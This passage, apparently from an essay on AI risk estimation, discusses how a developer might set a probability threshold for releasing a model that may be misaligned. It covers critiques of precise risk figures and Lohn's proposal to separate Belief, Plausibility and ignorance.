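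One reply to their argument is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. With the 1% threshold above, a developer that releases the model is acting as if the probability of misalignment were below 1%, whether or not anyone has written this down. Writing the estimate down lets critics ask which prior and pass rates it depends on. This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify precise estimates. Releasing the model implies only "below 1%", and a panel may be able to defend that without being able to choose between 0.3% and 0.03%.

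Another reply comes from Aryeh Englander, who points out in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary. Similarly, an unreliable prior for a particular model doesn't justify releasing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of possible risks. For a developer, that is close to sensitivity analysis. If better monitoring is worth its cost whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%, the developer can introduce it without deciding which camp is right, though the decision to release may still depend on that.

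### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes describing uncertainty with more than one number. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. Your *Belief* in a star is 1/6, because you have evidence for a star on only one of the six sides. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two represents ignorance.

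For AI risk, Lohn proposes that experts divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the outcome and against it.

The answers could reveal what a disagreement is about. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups started with median estimates of 0.1% and 25%. Lohn calculates a probability from the two certainties alone, by dividing the certainty in catastrophe by their sum. Both groups could then have the same Belief:

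| Group | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Ignorance | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

On these figures, the two groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn chose the figures to show that this is possible, and nobody has asked the groups for their own. But he thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs do differ.

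One problem with the method is that the implied probability is very unstable when ignorance is high. If the concerned group's certainty in catastrophe rose from 0.05% to 0.15%, its implied probability would jump from 25% to 50%.

Combining experts' judgments is also difficult. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if both assign the remainder to ignorance, but one standard rule gives 4.2% if both assign it to no catastrophe happening. Lohn acknowledges that the available rules can give strange and varied results, and says his main aim is to describe and communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately.

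The proposal doesn't give the developer a clear rule for deciding whether to release a single model. A model that nobody has tested has a Belief in misalignment of 0% and a Plausibility of 100%. If the developer compares Belief with its 1% threshold, it will release a model it knows nothing about. If it uses Plausibility instead, it will hold back every model unless it is more than 99% certain that the model is aligned. This very cautious policy may be sensible when the harm is extreme, but the developer would have to defend it separately.

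Publishing the prior and the likelihood ratio shows part of what Lohn wants to make visible. Two models can both have a 10% probability of misalignment, one because its prior was 10% and nobody has tested it, and the other because its prior was 50% and test results favoured alignment by 9 to 1. Lohn's two questions are still worth asking, because an expert who says 10% but admits to having almost no evidence either way gives the developer a good reason to look for a more informative test before deciding.
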